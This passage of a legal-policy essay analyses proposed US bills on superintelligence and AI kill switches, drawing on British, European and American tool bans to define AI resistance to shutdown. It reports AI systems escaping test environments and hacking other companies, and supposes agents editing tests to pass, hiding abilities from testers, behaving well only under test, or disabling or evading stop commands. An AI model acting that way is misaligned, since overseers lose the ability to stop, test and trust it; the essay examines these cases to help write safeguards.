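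If the six characteristics are the complete list, the phrase "could lead to" adds little, because a prosecutor would go straight to the list. If they are examples, the phrase has almost no limit, since writing code, doing mathematics or designing better chips could all lead to superintelligence. Drafters can easily fix this by writing "means any of the following" and deleting the general phrase, but legislators would then have to amend the law when a new danger appears.

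### What people could no longer do, and what it would cost them

According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays a precursor. Deployment includes internal use, so a laboratory couldn't use such a model for its own research, even if it never sold it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill wouldn't fine a laboratory for that use. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) also lists acquiring and distributing among the acts forbidden for superintelligence.

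"Possess" could cover people who download open weights and, unless the statute exempts testing, outside testers whom a laboratory hires to check whether a model has a banned ability. It could also cover whoever holds a model while engineers remove the ability, which takes time. "Fund" covers investors and grant-makers, who usually know much less about a model than its developers do. If a venture fund bought shares in a company in 2025 and the company's newest model turned out to have a banned ability in 2027, the drafter would have to decide whether keeping the shares counts as funding.

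The pause is narrower in one way: it applies only to advanced models that meet certain technical requirements. Once the department has its rules in place, a developer would submit its plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

According to the sponsors' summaries, the pause has no fixed end date. It lasts until a department that doesn't yet exist has started work and established its rules, so delay at the department would prolong it. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm a secretary, and officials would have to write rules on questions that researchers haven't settled. An administration hostile to the law could also end the pause quickly by adopting weak rules. To prevent this, a drafter might set a minimum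 standard for the rules in the statute itself.

The criminal penalties apply to recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the result or was sure of it. Tom's Guide reports that "certain company decisionmakers" and unaffiliated individuals could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who takes orders at a large laboratory may therefore face less risk of prosecution than a hobbyist working alone.

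Recklessness fits badly with "could lead to". Suppose testers tell an executive that a new model is unusually good at planning long projects, which isn't among the five reported characteristics. If the list isn't exhaustive, a prosecutor could say that the executive ignored a risk that this skill might lead to superintelligence. The crime would then be disregarding the possibility that something else was possible. A legislature can much more easily attach recklessness to a fairly definite fact, such as whether a model disabled its stop command in a specified test.

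Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A company could also lose its authorisation to operate, and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. If it forfeited the weights, the government would hold the banned system, at least until the department had supervised its destruction. Someone would have to guard the system in the meantime, and dissolving the company would have ended the jobs of the engineers who know how to do that.

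### The sponsors' case, and Casar's smaller bill

Sanders and Casar argue that they are only holding the companies to their own promises. In their September 3 release, they cite Meta's statement that it would "stop development" of technology it couldn't operate safely, OpenAI's statement that it would halt further development in similar circumstances, and Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors say none of the three took meaningful steps to keep those promises after the break-ins of summer 2026. Casar also told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

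This is a strong argument for making some duty to stop compulsory, but a weaker one for this ban. The companies promised to stop if their safeguards failed, while the precursor clause applies whether or not the safeguards work. A laboratory with a well-contained model that speeds up AI research would therefore break the law without breaking its promise.

Some people inside the industry want the stricter rule anyway. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. If they are right about the odds, banning some useful systems by mistake would matter little by comparison. Brendan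 Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Most of the incidents behind the bill were break-ins, in which systems got out of test environments and into other companies' computers. The sponsors cite no case of a system refusing an order to stop. The break-ins do support a general worry about control, and a system that can break into another company's server may well be able to interfere with its own controls. But they don't show how often systems do so, which a legislature would want to know before making shutdown resistance a separate crime.

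In November, Casar called for a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the September bill, according to *Reason*.

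That answer does not settle how to word the ban. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill that borrowed "automate or greatly accelerate" would raise the same dispute about existing systems. A more promising version would regulate the process of improvement instead of the model's capacity for it. Congress could forbid companies to let an AI system start training its successor without a named person's written approval. The company would know at the time whether it was complying, and inspectors could check the approvals against the computing records. Approvals might become a formality when there are hundreds a week, so the law would also need to specify how much the person has to review. Such a bill would not directly address resistance to shutdown.

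### Lieu's alternative

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security administer its control duty through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends federal civilian networks. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a finished model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Most of these requirements would take effect only after the Secretary issues a rule, which the U.S. House text requires within 90 days of enactment. Voluntary standards explaining how to shut a system down would follow within 180 days, so companies might have to comply before seeing them.

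The duty depends on two thresholds, one for the system and one for the company. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing. A dollar threshold means Congress doesn't have to choose a number of operations, but cloud prices change. Suppose a company uses 60 million chip-hours at a market price of $2 an hour, for a total of $120 million. If the price falls to $1.50, the same work costs $90 million. The bill doesn't specify which date's price applies, so the same model might be covered when its developer trains it but not a year later.

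The company must also operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The bill would not cover a start-up that spent $300 million on training, launched in March 2027 and took in $2 billion by December until January 2028. It would not cover a laboratory that kept its only large model for internal use. It might also not cover a company that published weights for download without hosting them, although the government could argue that offering a download is a similar mechanism.

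The Secretary would have to revisit both definitions every year, considering the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and how developers make the weights available. These revisions could close some of the gaps, but a future Secretary could also use them to narrow the law a good deal without asking Congress.

### Who sabotages, and whose goal

A company would have 15 days after learning of a "covered incident" to report it. The first kind of incident is "Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology." That clause does not specify who or what commits the sabotage, while the clause on concealment covers hiding an ability, intention or action "by such technology". Courts often assume that a legislature intends a difference in wording to carry a difference in meaning, so a judge would probably read the sabotage clause to include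 sabotage by people.

On that reading, a hacker who blocks an order to stop a model has caused a covered incident, and a broken network switch may count as "interference" too. Including people makes sense if the purpose is to protect the ability to shut models down, because a shutdown that fails because someone was bribed is as dangerous as one that fails because of software. It makes less sense if the government wants to count how often AI systems resist, since the reports would mix those cases with human interference. Drafters could serve both purposes by requiring companies to state who or what interfered.

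The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much broader. It covers a system that, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to the system's own weights. These examples don't limit the general phrase, because the word "including" introduces them.

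A programmer might ask a coding assistant to make a failing program pass its tests, and the assistant might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. It has then arguably pursued a goal, passing the tests, that neither its developer nor its operator intended in that form. An AI customer-service agent that its operator rewards for short calls may learn to hang up on difficult customers. Both are ordinary faults, irritating and sometimes costly, and engineers fix many like them. Misuse may also count as pursuing an unintended goal, because a criminal who talks a chatbot into writing malware has given it a goal that its developer and operator don't share.

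None of this requires a minimum level of harm. Another clause covers unintended conduct only if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but most such events would probably already count as loss-of-control scenarios, so the threshold has little effect. Even a rare fault recurs daily in a heavily used model, so a company could constantly have possible incidents to review. The bill forgives trivial violations corrected within 30 days, but that provision excuses a late or missing report without narrowing what counts as an incident.

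The general phrase may also miss a case in which an operator deliberately tells an agent to stay online after its developer orders a shutdown. The company could deny that this is a loss of control because the operator intended the goal. The sabotage clause would cover this case, which is a good reason for having separate clauses. A narrower definition could keep the four examples, delete the general phrase, and add a provision for other unauthorised actions that cause a stated amount of damage.

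### The testing exclusion

An incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Without this exclusion, a laboratory would have to report to the government each time its testers got a model to resist shutdown.

But the exclusion may also cover the incidents that alarmed Congress. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Claude models reached the internet from environments run by outside evaluators, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. Each developer could argue that this happened during structured testing.

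The government could argue that a model that has escaped onto someone else's server is no longer being red-teamed, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which carries no such condition. A reading that favors the developer could extend the exclusion even to a model that escaped from a test and caused deaths. Lieu's drafters can't be blamed for not anticipating this, since their text is dated July 13 and OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month.

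The bill has the same weakness on concealment, since hiding an ability from testers wouldn't be a covered incident. Concealment is especially worrying during an evaluation, because the developer relies on the result when deciding what to release. The bill could instead exclude only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. Laboratories could then provoke their models without reporting every result, but would have to report an escape. Congress could ask for a periodic summary of concealment during tests, which would be less of a burden than a report on every run.

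### Emergency orders

The broad definitions are harder to tolerate because they trigger emergency powers as well as paperwork. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could decide that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to cut off users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

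Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators can run a saved copy in isolation to find out why the system interfered with a shutdown. Destroying the copy, as Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence, removes the danger it poses, but also most of the evidence. The better choice depends on whether anyone can store the copy safely.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. At the maximum penalty of $20 million a day, a company that defied the order for 25 days would owe $500 million, as much as the smallest covered company earns from its system in a year.

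These procedures let an official shut down a product before a judge has reviewed the case. That speed is justified when an agent is spreading through hospital networks, but the same procedures apply when a chatbot has hung up on some customers. The main protection is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown for a minor fault. It would be safer to reserve shutdown orders for a shorter list of incidents, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or causing deaths, and use the wide definition only for reports.

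The bill also leaves a gap before an incident happens. The Secretary may give an emergency order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". The graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities, apply earlier, when there is evidence of a credible risk. But the company would only have to be able to take those measures. If it declined to take them, the government might have to go to court for an order. Someone who fears that the first serious incident could leave no chance to respond would find this inadequate and have more reason to prefer the Sanders–Casar approach.

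### Britain, and what survives the end of the Congress

British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligent AI, Perrigo reported in September. A British ban on developing it would matter beyond Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The bill's prospects depend heavily on ministers, because the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons and bills from individual members seldom become law without government help.

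The immediate obstacle for the federal bills is the end of the 119th Congress on January 3, 2027, when any bill that both chambers haven't passed lapses. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide, and the Associated Press had reported from the start that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has also resisted calls for more federal oversight. The July text of the AI Kill Switch Act leaves its bill number and committee blank. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

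Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona argued in November that a pause and a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). But with only weeks left in December, both bills will probably have to wait for the next Congress. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them with new numbers, and could correct the definitions then.

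## What existing bans on tools teach the drafter

Whoever redrafts those definitions can borrow from existing laws. Legislatures have long banned tools such as hidden microphones, gun parts and copying software for what they can do, and some of the newest bans cover AI systems. Nearly all of these laws add a second condition besides ability, such as what the maker built the tool for, what else people use it for, how much more work it needs before it works, or which safeguards it lacks. That condition usually determines whether honest people can keep similar tools.

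### Made or adapted for a use

The closest enacted law to a ban on an AI capability is section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers model weights on a hard drive as well as paid access to a model on someone else's server. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone produced an image.

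The words "for use for" make the offence depend on the model's purpose. Without them it might cover many ordinary image models, since a model that can draw children and can draw nudity may be able to combine the two. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It describes the targets as offenders who fine-tune existing models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. British law already banned the images but not these models. A prosecutor can usually prove the purpose from the training data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, and nobody could plausibly claim another use for those models.

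The factsheet's promise is firmer than section 72, which contains no exemption for developers as a class. If a company learns that many customers use its model to make abuse images, and then loosens the model's restrictions to keep their business, it has arguably adapted the model for that use. The company would say it was only trying to sell subscriptions. Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), the official record of the debate, shows that ministers were still making what they called minor drafting changes to clarify the offence in March 2026. The enacted section still doesn't define "for use".

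The ban on possession is tolerable because the purpose test already limits which tools are forbidden. Parliament still added two defences, which the accused must prove. One is for someone who received the tool unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The other is for someone who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. An internet service that stores users' files is also protected if it didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly on finding out. These defences would be much weaker in a ban on models able to resist shutdown. Once a laboratory had tested its open-weight model and publicly reported that the model could disable a stop command, everyone who had read the report and kept the model would have cause to suspect what it could do.

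Section 72 does not show that such a ban works in practice. The official text still marked it as not in force in late August 2026. Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force, including the pornography offences reported in IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*, so section 72 may now be in force too.

### When the maker denies the purpose

Parliament faced a harder problem with fake nude pictures of real people, because many came from a general-purpose product. Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of pictures that "undressed" people without their consent. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reports that Grok's image generator had a "spicy mode" for adult content, but people also used the generator for ordinary pictures. If Parliament had banned tools made for undressing people, xAI could have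 argued that Grok was not one.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, deals with that reply in two steps. First, it forbids making, adapting or supplying a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", and the court judges that purpose by what a reasonable person would think it was in all the circumstances. The company's account of its intentions is only part of the evidence, alongside its advertising, its menus and its response to complaints. Second, the accused has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence.

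The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, calls this a strict liability offence, meaning that prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. They must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would see it as meant for that use. The ministries argue that the accused should bear the burden of the "reasonable steps" defence because a company knows what precautions it took, while a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it took none.

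A general chatbot might fall outside the ban at the first step, if the jury thought xAI supplied it for making pictures of all kinds. A coding agent that can disable its stop script would almost certainly fall outside it, since no reasonable person would think a company sold the agent for that purpose. The second step is more useful for drafting a shutdown law, because a company can prove that it moved the stop script to another machine, tested the stop command and fixed what failed, whatever abilities its model turned out to have.

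### Permission to test

British law on abuse images made it legally risky for developers to test their safeguards, and a ban on the capability to resist shutdown would have the same side effect. To learn whether its model could produce illegal images, a developer had to try, and a successful test meant creating one. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concluded that companies wanting to run such tests were "legally blocked, or face[d] significant legal risk," so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed.

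Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers investigating a technology's purpose (whether it "may have been made or adapted for use" to create prohibited material) and testing its ability (whether it "may be used to create" such material). Parliament therefore based the crime on purpose and treated ability as something for testers to study.

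A drafter could copy that division, but perhaps not the method. Section 111 came into force in June 2026, but it protects nobody until a minister uses the power it gives to make regulations and then authorises someone. The *Delegated powers memorandum* gives a fair reason for the delay, that the conditions for safe testing are technical and will change. The delay may be justified for abuse images, since a careless tester can do harm by leaking the results. But a test of shutdown resistance produces a log file, so an American bill could exempt testing in an isolated environment from the day the ban starts.

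### Missing safeguards in the European bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act originally banned eight practices, and those bans have applied since February 2025. Most of them describe a purpose or a use. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, although the same software may be lawful in other settings. The ban on manipulative techniques is wider because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, so a company can breach it without intending that result.

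Two more bans apply from December 2, 2026, one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They prohibit placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They don't prohibit building one and keeping it in a laboratory, so they are mainly bans on release. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

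*Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes two ways a system can fall under the new bans. Generating the material may be its intended purpose, as with a "nudifier" app, or the material may be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safety measures in place. The second route is the best model in current law for a rule on shutdown. It covers a general-purpose system whose maker never sought the forbidden ability, and it lets the maker comply by controlling the ability rather than removing it. The word "reproducible" should also exclude a strange result that nobody can get twice.

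In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a blunter ban on systems that "enable" the generation of such content, while Finland opposed complicating the negotiations with new prohibitions. "Enable" is close to a test of whether a system can produce the content at all. Read literally, it could have covered a well-guarded image model because someone might get past its safeguards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the adopted rules also distinguish between providers, who develop and supply systems, and deployers, who use them. That distinction makes sense because a deployer often can't change the model.

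The digital-rights network EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong procedure, and that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home. The export objection matters more for shutdown than for intimate images, because an agent sold only to foreign customers could still copy itself onto European servers. The British generator offences, by contrast, also cover what British nationals and companies do abroad.

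### Primarily useful for something forbidden

American law has a longer record with tools that have both good and bad uses. Since 1968 a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2512, has made it a crime to make, possess or sell a listening device if its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The accused must know or have reason to know this. Any small microphone can bug a room, so Congress needed a way to avoid banning microphones in general. The Senate committee's examples of forbidden devices included a transmitter disguised as a martini olive, whose only obvious advantage over other microphones is that people don't notice it.

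The test also works on software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that let a buyer secretly monitor the calls and messages on someone else's phone, and a court fined him $500,000. A phone app can record calls for many lawful reasons, but StealthGenie was designed to run where the phone's owner wouldn't see it, and that design supplied much of the proof.

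The 1998 statute against tools for defeating copy protection, 17 U.S.C. 1201, bans selling or distributing a tool that meets any one of three tests. The tool is "primarily designed or produced for" getting round the protection, it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" besides that, or the seller markets it for that use. A plaintiff without access to the maker's design documents can therefore use sales data or advertisements.

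The leading case began in 2000, when film studios sued the publisher of the magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The defence said that programmers had written it so that people could watch their DVDs on Linux, a free operating system with no licensed player. The trial judge held that this motive was irrelevant because the program was designed to decrypt DVDs, and an appeals court upheld the order against the publisher in 2001. On the same reasoning, a researcher who trained a model to resist shutdown would have no defence in showing that the aim was to learn how to prevent such resistance. Congress made the law somewhat less harsh by including exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and a shutdown statute would need exceptions of its own.

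Both statutes depend on comparing a tool's forbidden use with its other uses, which limits their help in drafting a ban on an AI capability. Nearly everything a general coding model does is lawful, so it would still be primarily useful for coding even if it could disable any stop command. A ban worded this way would cover a small program sold for disabling shutdown controls but not the powerful general systems that worry Sanders and Casar.

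### How much work remains

Gun laws have to deal with things that aren't yet weapons. Under the federal definition, a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule applying this to kits from which buyers assemble untraceable guns at home. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject a challenge to the rule as a whole. The evidence showed that someone who had never seen one of the kits before could turn it into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court added that other kits might need too much work to qualify, and left those for later cases.

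The ATF's definition of "readily" lists factors for officials to consider, including time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense and the availability of parts. Those factors apply quite well to fine-tuning. A statute could treat a model as having an ability if a programmer of ordinary skill could add or restore that ability with public software, within a stated number of days and for less than a stated sum. That wording would be much better than "can easily be modified", the phrase in the first Sanders–Casar summary.

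Treating a model like a gun kit raises two difficulties. First, fine-tuning gets cheaper, so a model that was lawful when its developer published it could become illegal a year later without any change to it. The law would have to set a date for measuring the cost of fine-tuning, and for open weights that would have to be the date of publication. Second, the buyer of a pistol kit wants a pistol, whereas a general model can be adapted with equally little work to thousands of uses, most of them harmless.

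*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) shows the risk of defining a banned tool by its mechanism. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth so that the trigger keeps hitting the shooter's finger and the rifle fires hundreds of rounds a minute. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the ATF classified them as machine guns. The Supreme Court rejected that classification 6–3 because the trigger still moved once for every shot.

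A gun ban that defines a weapon by its mechanism can miss a rifle that has the same effect by other means. A shutdown statute would have the same weakness if it forbade systems that "delete, disable or alter" a stop command. An agent could leave the command alone and start a copy of itself on another machine, or persuade the operator not to give the order. A drafter should describe the result to be prevented, such as a system that keeps running after an authorised stop, and list methods only as examples. Even a precise definition also needs a mental element. In *Staples v. United States*, the Supreme Court required proof that the accused knew of the features that made the weapon a machine gun.

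### Products that behave well only in the test

Unlike most tool bans, the Clean Air Act and its regulations address manufacturers who might cheat on the emissions test. The statute forbids making, selling or installing a vehicle part if "a principal effect" of the part is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" the emission controls, and the person knows or should know that someone will use it that way. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations separately define a "defeat device" in new cars as a design element that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver would normally meet. The definition has exceptions, such as when the official test already includes those conditions or when the engine needs protection from damage.

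Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met emissions limits in the tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess in 2013 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

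A similar rule for AI would compare how often a model stops on command in official tests and in ordinary work. A developer would break the rule if its model stopped every time in tests but ignored 1 command in 500 in ordinary work. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, whereas some AI models learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The EPA's definition would still work in that case because it is based on effects. The felony charges against Volkswagen depended on what people in the company knew. It makes sense to divide liability for shutdown the same way, with civil penalties for the difference in behaviour and prison only for those who knew about it and hid it.

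Carmakers must also describe these design elements to the EPA when they apply for approval. Concealing one is therefore a separate violation, and it is much easier to prove than a disputed claim about engineering. An AI developer can't list elements it didn't design, but it could list the conditions in which it has seen its model ignore a stop command.

### Purpose without a list of tools

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, relies on purpose more than any of these statutes do. It defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as their "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The treaty also covers newly invented poisons without any amendment. Because the definition refers to quantities,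 inspectors can check how much of a chemical a government holds and don't have to rely only on its stated intentions.

AI has rough equivalents of types and quantities. If a model has been trained to resist shutdown, a research purpose could explain one copy on a university machine with no internet connection, but not a thousand copies on servers rented under false names. A statute could make such facts evidence of purpose without making any of them a crime.

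The treaty's definition worked less well when Congress carried it into criminal law. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction couldn't stand. The majority refused to assume, without a clear statement from Congress, that a law against chemical warfare covered a local assault. Governments applying a treaty to one another can be expected to ignore an assault like Bond's, but the drafter of a criminal statute has to add a limit of scale to exclude it. A statute banning an AI capability needs the same kind of limit to exclude a student whose agent can edit a script on a laptop.

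### The rare ban on bare ability

Congress once used "capable of" without a purpose test. In 1992 it told the Federal Communications Commission to refuse approval to scanning radios "capable of" receiving mobile-phone frequencies, or of "readily being altered by the user" to receive them. Most mobile calls were unencrypted then, and hobbyists were listening in. Congress also banned making or importing such scanners for use in the United States, even if the manufacturer intended them only for listening to air traffic.

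This law was reasonable because the ability it banned was narrow and manufacturers had full control over it. An engineer could block the phone frequencies and leave the rest of the radio working, and a technician could check the result on a bench. The commission later required manufacturers to put the tuning circuits out of users' reach. A ban on shutdown resistance has none of these advantages. A coding agent that can edit files can also edit a stop script, so a developer can't remove that ability and still have a working agent.

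The coding agent that can edit its own stop script would fare very differently under each of these tests.

| Test | Example in law | What an investigator must show | Result for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made or adapted for | British abuse-image generators | The maker's purpose | Lawful, unless someone trained or set it up to defeat the script |
| Primarily useful for | American listening devices and copying tools | That other uses are minor | Lawful |
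| Readily convertible to | American firearms | How little time, skill and money the change takes | Illegal even after the company withdraws the file permission, which takes seconds to restore |
| Capable of | American radio scanners | One successful test | Illegal while it has the permission |
| Foreseeable, without safeguards | The EU's new bans | A repeatable result and inadequate precautions | Illegal if it keeps editing the script and the company leaves the permission in place |
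| Less effective outside the test | American emission rules | A difference between test and normal use | Illegal if it spares the script only in tests |

### A model whose maker never wanted the ability

Legislatures have mostly avoided banning tools solely for what they can do, because capability is a poor guide to danger. Kitchen knives and chlorine can both kill. A test based on a tool's purpose, or on the balance of its uses, separates dangerous cases from ordinary ones and is feasible for prosecutors to prove. It also gives makers fair warning, since people generally know what they are building a thing for.

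That reasoning assumes that someone intends the harm. This is true of abuse-image generators, listening devices and copying tools, which people make for others who want to misuse them. But shutdown resistance may arise without anyone intending it, as a side effect of training a model to finish its tasks. In that case, no one would be liable under a purpose test, or under a primary-use test, because the model's main uses are legitimate. People who worry about unintended resistance have good reason to say that the traditional wording misses the case they care about most. Banning any model "capable of" resisting shutdown would cover that case, but it would also ban almost every competent agent.

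The European wording on missing safeguards is the most promising solution. Adapted to shutdown, it might forbid anyone to put an AI system into service, including inside their own company, "if continued operation after an authorised stop is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it". The coding agent would become lawful once its operator moved the stop script out of the agent's reach. A second offence in the British style, for making or adapting a system for use in resisting shutdown, would cover malicious fine-tuners. Isolated research would be exempt from this offence.

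Under the first offence, a court must decide which measures are adequate, and for the most capable models perhaps nobody knows. MIRI's researchers would say that no safeguard is adequate against a superintelligence. If so, the clause bans putting one into service but doesn't stop a laboratory from training it. The question is much easier for ordinary agents, because a court can compare the company's precautions with those of its competitors and with what its own engineers recommended.

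## Defining resistance to shutdown

The European-style clause would make a provider liable for "continued operation after an authorised stop", and lawyers could dispute nearly every word of that phrase. A program that restarts after a crash has continued to operate, and a stranger who types "stop" to a customer-service agent has given a kind of instruction. Before the clause can work, its drafter has to decide what counts as an instruction to stop, who may give one, what the system must do or fail to do to violate the clause, and whether delay and persuasion count. The drafter also has to decide whether the system's purpose matters and whether someone must first have told it that stopping takes priority over its work.

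### What counts as an instruction

A statute could define a shutdown instruction as "any event that would end the system's operation" or as "an instruction to stop, sent through a channel set up for that purpose". Companies usually run important programs, including AI agents, under a small supervising program that restarts them when they crash. Under the first definition, an agent hosted this way resists shutdown every time it recovers from a memory fault. The second definition excludes these recoveries because nobody told the agent to stop.

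Even when someone does want the agent to stop, how they stop it matters. Supervising programs generally leave a program off if an administrator stops it through the supervisor. If the administrator kills the program directly, the supervisor may restart it as if it had crashed. The restart is a nuisance, but the proper stop command still works.

The definition should cover orders to pause, limit or replace a system, as well as orders to stop it completely. An agent that obeyed every order to stop but sabotaged its own replacement would defeat much of the statute's purpose. Lieu's bill, which he introduced in July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also covers throttling and suspending a system, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The milder measures in the U.S. House of Representatives text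 include moving work to a backup or to an earlier version of the system.

The definition of resistance to shutdown should not cover disobeying every kind of order. Congress Docket summarises the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as AI behaving contrary to, or subverting, human instructions or oversight. That wording covers an AI that blocks a shutdown, but also one that writes three paragraphs when asked for two.

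### Who may give it

Suppose a caller pretends to be a hospital's head of IT and tells the hospital's scheduling agent to shut down. If the law covers instructions from "any user or operator", an agent that ignores the caller has resisted shutdown, and the law in effect requires agents to let any caller switch them off. If the law covers only instructions from "a person entitled to stop the system", the agent has not broken it.

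It is better to make entitlement a question of fact and have ordinary software, outside the model, check a password or key. If the second wording were softened to "a person whom the system reasonably believes to be entitled", an agent could disobey its real operator by wrongly concluding that the operator was an impostor, and the operator's lawyers would defend the agent's reasoning. With a password or key check, a thief with a stolen key could still turn the agent off, but for most software, stopping needlessly does less harm than refusing to stop.

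Malware raises a different problem about who has the authority to stop a system. Some malware hides copies of itself and reinstalls them when the computer's owner deletes the original, yet it may still obey its author. If only the "operator" can give an authorised stop, the author is arguably the operator, and the malware hasn't resisted one. Adding "or the owner of the computer on which it runs" solves this. Most malware contains no AI, so a ban on AI systems wouldn't cover it, though computer-crime laws already do. The added words would matter for a worm that used a language model to find new hiding places.

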